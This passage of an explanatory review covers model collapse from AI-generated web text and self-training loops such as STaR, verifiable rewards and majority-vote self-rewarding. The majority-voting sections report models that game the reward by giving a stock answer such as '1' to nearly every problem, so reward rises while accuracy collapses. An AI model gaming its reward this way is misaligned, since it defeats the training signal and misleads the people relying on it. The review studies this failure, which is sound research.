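Hodel and West suggest that different models correct one another's errors. But each of the 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of the text per round, so they may simply have changed more slowly. The main experiment used beam search and discarded old data, both of which make collapse worse. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of how many ideas a model can express.

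Vu and colleagues consider companies that share some training data but have private collections too. One company's model can learn about a topic from published text that another company's model generated, even if it was not trained on the private documents behind that text. Their theory and experiments suggest that this can improve models while making them more alike. A user who asks three such models the same question would then get better answers, but agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than before.

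*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) works out which networks of models avoid collapse. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on human data and on A's output. Both collapse, because A's errors keep growing and passing to B. If A also gets fresh human data in each round, neither collapses. The human data can also reach a model indirectly, through other models. A company that collects plenty of human writing could therefore still be harmed by the output of another company that doesn't.

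The proofs cover standard statistical models under mild assumptions, and developers of large language models can filter or ignore a bad source. Still, the result shows why the average share of human data across the whole web can be misleading.

### Small languages

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that communities with little text online have the most to lose. Suppose a language has 10,000 human-written web pages, and a company publishes 90,000 pages of poor machine translation into it. Nine tenths of the pages in that language would then be synthetic. Adding 90,000 synthetic pages to the hundreds of millions of English pages in a single crawl would barely change the proportion that is synthetic.

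These communities also find it harder to make up for the damage. Jarvis and colleagues use a linear regression model by Dohmatob and colleagues to compare how much more data it takes to reduce an error from 0.1 to about 0.01. It takes 10 times as much if the data are clean, and about 100 times as much if 10% of the data are synthetic. A large company might be able to collect that, but that much text may not exist in a small language.

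Their paper gives reasons for concern but doesn't measure harm to any particular language. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on non-English pages (17%) than on English ones (33%), which is somewhat reassuring. But they combined all the other languages, so a few badly affected small ones would not show up. Dolezal and colleagues also note that AI translation could give speakers of small languages useful knowledge. A good translation of a medical guide might help both its readers and a model trained on it, so it matters whether someone who speaks the language checks the text.

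### How a false claim could circulate

Suppose a small museum's website says it opened in 1908. A model that has never read the page guesses 1918 when asked, and three travel websites publish its answer. The next model trains on one page with the right year and three with the wrong one, so it may well repeat the mistake, and its users may then publish it on more websites. A reader who checks several pages would be misled too, because the three travel websites look like independent sources.

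Each step is plausible, since models invent details, people publish their output, and finetuning on plausible false documents can implant a false claim. How often the full loop occurs is unknown. Dolezal and colleagues checked the rate of false statements on websites and found no significant link to the amount of AI text. If anything, months with more AI text had slightly fewer false statements. This makes a large, general rise in falsehoods unlikely, at least up to mid-2025. But mistakes about small museums could multiply with little effect on an average over ordinary websites, and few people would notice them.

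### Archives, provenance and detection

The simplest protection is to keep text from before 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading developers already have such collections. These archives can preserve rare facts and styles of writing, but they don't cover events in 2026, and they contain plenty of human errors.

For newer text, detection can reduce the amount of AI writing but not remove it. Suppose a developer has a collection of English pages, 33% of which contain AI text, and discards every page that Visokay and colleagues' main detector flags. At the error rates they report, about 13% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, and the developer would lose 4.5% of the human pages. If the pages combined English and another language, the developer would lose more than a quarter of the human pages. Many websites in small languages may combine languages in this way, so a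 filter meant to prevent collapse could remove the text most at risk.

Myakala and colleagues propose judging a whole collection at once, so that errors on individual documents partly cancel out. Their program measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much the text's predictability differs across three small language models. It then calculates how far these values are from those of text written before AI text became common, allowing for their normal variation and correlations. The program ranked collections by contamination fairly well, even when the synthetic text came from types of model not used to develop it. But legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive and need their own thresholds. The experiments also showed that removing more text than was actually synthetic could do harm.

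Dolezal and colleagues expect detection to become less reliable and favour cryptographic records that show where a text came from. Such records could help a developer find pages that people wrote, or notice that three travel websites had copied one chatbot's answer. They would not show that a claim was true, since people can sign mistakes or paste in a model's output. Most existing pages have no such record, and discarding them would remove much human writing.

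For that reason, *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking the content of pages or the provenance of their sources instead of relying on filters for surface quality. Checking every claim on the web would be too expensive, but developers could start with claims that appear on only a few pages or that newer pages contradict. In the museum's case, an archived copy of its website from 2015 would raise doubts about 1918, and the museum's records could settle the matter.

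## When does training on its own answers improve a model, and when does it entrench errors?

In the museum example, a model's wrong date got back into training data by accident. Developers also train models on their own answers deliberately, because answers written by experts are expensive and may not exist for the hardest problems. They have the model write several answers to each question, use a judge to decide which to keep, and train the model on those. Then they repeat the process with the newly trained model. Whether the model improves depends largely on the judge.

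### Judging answers from outside

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential version of this loop in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They had questions with known answers but few worked solutions. Given some examples, the model generated reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They finetuned the model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from finetuning a model 30 times larger.

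The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 was too weak to get started, even in arithmetic. A lot of bad reasoning also passes the check when questions have few possible answers. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 80. If these are yes-or-no questions, about 40 guesses will be right, so about two thirds of the solutions that pass will be lucky guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, hardly any guesses will pass.

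Developers now often use the same kind of check in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe how this has improved models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A popular method called GRPO compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same question:

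advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 8 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

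How much a judge improves the training data depends on its likelihood ratio, the share of right answers it keeps divided by the share of wrong answers it keeps. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the judge keeps 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it keeps 380 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 86% of the new training data are correct. A judge that kept right and wrong answers equally often would leave the figure at 40%. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) concludes that developers need verification to keep improving models with synthetic data and avoid collapse. Its analysis of classification also covers imperfect judges, and shows that success depends on these two acceptance rates.

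The 60 wrong answers can still do lasting harm if they share a flaw. If the tests never include an empty list, programs that crash on empty lists will still pass, and training may make such programs more common.

Even a perfect judge may not help if the model's answers vary too little. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows this with linear regression. A model fitted to real data generates new values, a perfect judge accepts those within some distance of the truth, and a new model learns from the accepted values.

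For example, suppose y is really 2x but the model has learned 2.2x, and the judge accepts errors of up to 0.5. If the model always outputs 2.2x, the judge accepts its values for x between 0 and 2.5 and rejects them for larger x. All the accepted points lie on the line y = 2.2x, so the next model learns the same wrong slope. If the outputs instead vary randomly around 2.2x with a standard deviation of 1, the judge also accepts some values at larger x. At x = 5, where the outputs average 11 and the true value is 10, it accepts about 24% of them, and these average about 10.1. Training on the accepted values moves the slope close to 2.

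So some noise helps, though Sheen and Zhou find that too much makes the result worse. They compare the noise to the temperature at which a language model generates text. If developers adjust only some of the model's parameters, a stricter judge can also increase the error, because fewer examples remain and the fixed parameters keep their old mistakes. When developers adjust all the parameters and the judge is strict compared with the noise, each round shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor.

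### What a check of the final answer misses

Correct answers can come with reasoning that doesn't support them, as the maze experiments showed. Rahman and colleagues looked for this in language models during reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge whether each solution justified its answer. In mathematics, a Llama model's written steps supported its correct answers much less than a Qwen model's did.

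Llama 3.2 3B seems to have memorised answers where Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B learned methods it could reuse. When the researchers trained them on only eight mathematics problems, Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a separate test. Qwen took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common mistake. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with up to 90% of the answers wrong as with none, so a rising reward did not show that it was learning mathematics.

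Finetuning a Llama model on worked solutions beforehand helped considerably, while finetuning it on the same questions with only the final answers mostly did not. Both sets of training data included correct answers, so the difference suggests that the written reasoning matters. But the evidence that the reasoning became more faithful comes from a model's judgments, which can be wrong.

### Letting a model vote on its own answers

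When nobody knows the right answers, developers can have the model grade its own answers. In majority voting, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one.

Suppose there are 100 questions. On 70 of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore

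0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

With enough samples, the vote nearly always picks the right answer to the 70 questions and the same wrong answer to the 30. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that if the majority answer to a question doesn't change, training makes the model give that answer ever more often, until it gives no other. In their analysis, a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, though a real training step goes only part of the way. With a factor of 2, the example develops like this:

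| Updates | Right on the 70 questions | Right on the 30 questions | Overall accuracy | Answers matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 51% | 57% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 59% | 73% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 68% | 95% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 19 points although the model has learned nothing new about any question. The original model could already reach 70% if it was asked each question many times and its most common answer was used. Training lets it reach the same result in one attempt, much as a model can learn to give the product of two numbers directly when it previously had to work it out in writing.

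The trained model does worse on the other 30 questions. For any one of them, ten attempts by the original model would have included the right answer 97% of the time, so an outside judge could have found it. The trained model never produces it. The original model's answers to these questions also varied, which might have led a user to be careful, but the trained model gives the same answer every time to every question.

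Collecting more votes doesn't help with these questions, just as averaging a model's repeated estimates didn't remove their shared error. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 votes and 98% with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in votes makes the majority wrong 98% of the time instead of 73%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is generally no way to tell which case applies without outside supervision.

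### From improvement to collapse

The example levels off at 70%, but real models often do much worse if training continues. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B using the majority vote among 32 of its answers to each problem. The model's accuracy on separate mathematics tests peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

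On the third set, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward rose steeply. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes the reward, because every answer then matches the result of the vote.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained by majority vote ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer was "1".

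He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different ways of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or being confident. Some methods led to very short answers and others to endless repetition. Adjusting the settings delayed the collapse but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had initially favoured. In two of the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right, and in the third it changed from right to wrong.

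More encouragingly, the researchers found that training on small sets of problems did not lead to collapse. In one test, they trained a model on six problems, one at a time. Its most highly rewarded answers to these problems were mostly wrong, but it still learned to solve two other problems correctly. So training can improve a model's general approach even while reinforcing particular mistakes.

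Why does a model end up giving the same answer to unrelated questions? Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simple model in which each question has two possible answers, and the model's preference for one of them depends partly on a parameter that all the questions share. If p is the probability of one answer, majority voting among three samples pushes the preference by an average of

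F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. With N questions, the preference for that answer on question i then changes at a rate of

(η / N) × F_i + η × λ² × (average of F over all questions)

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each question. The more questions there are, the smaller each one's own share of the training becomes, but the shared term doesn't shrink.

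If half the questions favour each answer, the average of F is zero at first. A small chance imbalance grows as long as most questions are fairly undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. With few questions, each settles on its own answer before the imbalance becomes large, but with many, the shared parameter has time to pull them all to the same side. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

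Ding also tested the explanation on a small language model. Removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the theory was poor at predicting which runs would collapse.

A model appears to start entrenching its errors when it trains on majority answers that are wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed stable when researchers excluded the questions on which the majority answer was wrong. They could do this only because they knew the right answers.

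Other teams have found that the benefits depend heavily on the model. Rahman and colleagues got lasting gains from majority voting only with models that had extra training in mathematics. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the questions from three mathematics tests without giving it the answers. Majority voting raised its average score from 33.2% to 51.6%, compared with 78.7% when they trained it on the correct answers. They tested the model on the same questions they had trained it on, so the 78.7% partly reflects memorisation and overstates the advantage that correct answers would give on new problems.

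### What happens without any judge?

Training a model on exact samples of its own output should, on average, leave it unchanged. Suppose a model answers A with probability p = 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Training on an example of A raises its preference for A by an amount proportional to 1 − p, or 0.3. Training on an example of B lowers that preference by an amount proportional to p, or 0.7. The average change is

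0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

Each example of the rarer answer has a larger effect, which exactly makes up for its rarity. This holds for any number of possible answers because their probabilities add up to 1. If a majority vote removes the B examples, only the examples that push the model towards A remain.

A model can still drift when the average change is zero. The rare word's expected frequency in the earlier example stayed the same from round to round, yet the word eventually disappeared by chance. But the calculation implies that if models reliably become more confident when they train on their own answers, something other than random sampling must be responsible.

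In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 trivia questions, then finetuned it on its own unchecked answers. They did this five times, testing the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The model's confidence, however, became a worse guide to its accuracy. The original model was already far too confident, averaging 96%, so the researchers first rescaled its probabilities to match its accuracy. After five rounds, the same rescaling left its confidence 4.9 percentage points too high. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident.

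Most of the increase in confidence came from training on each answer twice. The model had drawn only one answer to each question, so the second pass pulled it towards that answer instead of its whole range of answers. The rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that here kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Whenever a single token reached 95%, no other token could be chosen, which happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% by the end. When the researchers used exact samples and trained on each only once, the model's uncertainty about its own text stayed level for all five rounds. They ran this version only once, but the result matches what the calculation predicts.

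Several popular remedies fixed one problem and caused another. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct ones, a standard defence against collapse, made the model badly underconfident. Keeping only the answers it was most confident about made its overconfidence worse in a single run. Rescaling the model's probabilities after each round so that its average uncertainty matched the original model's was simpler and worked well. This needs no correct answers during the loop, but it requires a starting model already calibrated against correct answers. It also can't show a user which confident answers are wrong, because it makes the model less sure of all of them.

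### Bringing out abilities that are already there

Training on unchecked output can also improve a model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write text with no prompt except the marker that opens a document. They collected about 5 million tokens from each model, then trained that model on them at a very low learning rate.

Qwen2.5 0.5B got better at reasoning, mathematics and programming, though one of its largest gains, on school arithmetic, soon faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary text did not produce these improvements. Llama 3.2 1B improved only on some multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, and it got worse at programming.

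The benefit depended on how well the text matched the model. The small Qwen model benefited most from its own text, less from text by a larger model in the same series, and still less from text by Qwen3 8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe. Llama's text often made it worse. Llama didn't benefit more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text wasn't simply better.

Alemohammad and colleagues think that this training brings out abilities the model already had but doesn't normally show. This would explain why the model needs no new information to improve, and why Llama, which may have learned less mathematics to begin with, gained so little. They checked whether the generated text resembled the test questions, and found that the passages least like school arithmetic problems improved performance on those problems as much as the other passages did. But they did not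 identify the mechanism, and they compared the model families using only one small model from each.

The models could have changed for two reasons, even though training on samples drawn exactly from a model's own probabilities should have no effect on average. They trained on the same text up to 40 times, which pulls a model towards that particular sample. Two of the three sets of text were also generated at temperatures at which the model's output doesn't match its own probabilities. Neither reason explains why the change should improve arithmetic.

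If the explanation is right, it affects how we should judge other experiments. Alemohammad and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which even random or incorrect rewards greatly improved a Qwen mathematics model but failed with Llama. Suppose a new way for models to judge their own answers improves a Qwen model. If almost any training would have done so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the result is weak evidence that the judgements were good. Comparing the method with random judgements, or testing it on a different family of models, would be much more informative.

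A model's test scores can also rise while it loses an ability they don't measure. In experiments with Pythia, another family of models, training on self-generated text reduced the models' ability to recite passages from their original training data by over 95%, while their test scores held steady or rose. This could protect private information, but it would make the models less useful to someone who wanted a document's exact wording.

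### The fuel gauge that checks itself

Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for the mistake of using a source to prove its own reliability. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank.

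Vogel used this story against reliabilism, the theory that people can know something if they came to believe it by a reliable method, even if they don't know that the method is reliable. If the gauge works, reliabilism implies that the driver knows how full her tank is each time she reads it, and each further step in her reasoning looks reasonable. Yet she surely can't learn that the gauge is reliable this way.

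In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the difficulty also affects other theories that let a source give us knowledge before we know it is reliable. Suppose a table looks red, and you conclude that it is red. It follows that it isn't a white table under a red light. But a white table under a red light would have looked the same, so you seem to have ruled out that possibility too easily. Philosophers still disagree about which step in such reasoning is wrong.

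The Bayesian answer is enough for judging a model's output. A belief based on the gauge will match its reading whether or not the gauge works, so the match is not evidence that the gauge is reliable, just as a follower's agreement with a guru is not evidence that the guru is reliable if the follower believes whatever the guru says.

Majority voting is slightly different, because a model's answers to the same question can disagree, which shows that some of them are wrong. Answers that agree can still all be wrong. Before the model is trained on the votes, agreement can be useful evidence that an answer is right, as researchers have shown by comparing votes with known answers. Training on the votes then weakens that evidence, because it produces agreement on right and wrong answers alike. In the example of 100 questions, the most common answer initially received 60% of the votes when it was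 right and 50% when it was wrong. After training, it received 100% in both cases.

### Can different questions check one another?

Even without an external check, a model's answers to different questions might expose its mistakes if they conflict with each other. Similarly, a driver can tell that something is wrong if the fuel gauge hasn't moved after 300 miles.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, reworded each mathematics problem. The model in training answered both versions many times and was rewarded when an answer to one version matched its majority answer to the other.

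With one set of 7,500 problems, cross-checked training stayed stable, while training with ordinary voting collapsed. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 93.7% on school arithmetic after cross-checked training, compared with 89.8% after ordinary voting. But the model scored 93.5% after ordinary voting on both the original and the rewritten problems, so nearly all of the gain came from more varied questions rather than cross-checking. With a larger set of about 14,000 problems, the cross-checked model collapsed too.

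A model that answers "1" to every question agrees with itself however the question is worded, so agreement doesn't show that its answers are correct. Comparing its answers to two wordings of a question can reveal that a particular phrase misled the model, but not that it used the same faulty method on both.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a second approach, in which a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, supplied the votes. Training remained stable on both sets of problems. A shortcut that suddenly appears in the model takes a long time to reach the teacher, so it earns little reward at first. But the teacher would share any mistake the model had from the start. After training on the larger set, the model scored 80.6% on a harder mathematics test, compared with 78.6% for ordinary voting and 86.6% for training with correct answers.

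Training can also use the steps within each solution to judge whether its answer is likely to be right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that the early steps of correct solutions usually already made the final answer more likely than its alternatives, while the steps of wrong solutions wavered more between answers. Rewarding models for steady solutions produced results close to those of training with correct answers. Steadiness can therefore be evidence of correctness, but the researchers needed known answers to establish the connection, and it could weaken once training rewards steadiness directly.

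A stricter test uses questions whose answers should differ in a predictable way. For example, a model's answer for the length of a 20-mile road in kilometres should be twice its answer for a 10-mile road. This would catch a model that always answered "1", and adding a question about any road whose length can't be zero would catch one that always answered "0". But a model that converted at 1.5 kilometres per mile would answer 15 and 30 and pass every test of this kind, because its answers conflict only with the real length of a mile, about 1.609 kilometres.

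A small set of problems with known answers can therefore reveal errors that no amount of self-agreement can. Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing a model regularly on such a set and stopping training when its accuracy starts to fall. Two hundred problems would easily reveal a collapse from 44% to 2.4%. They would be much less likely to reveal the mistake about miles if only one problem in a thousand involved miles, because there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 did.
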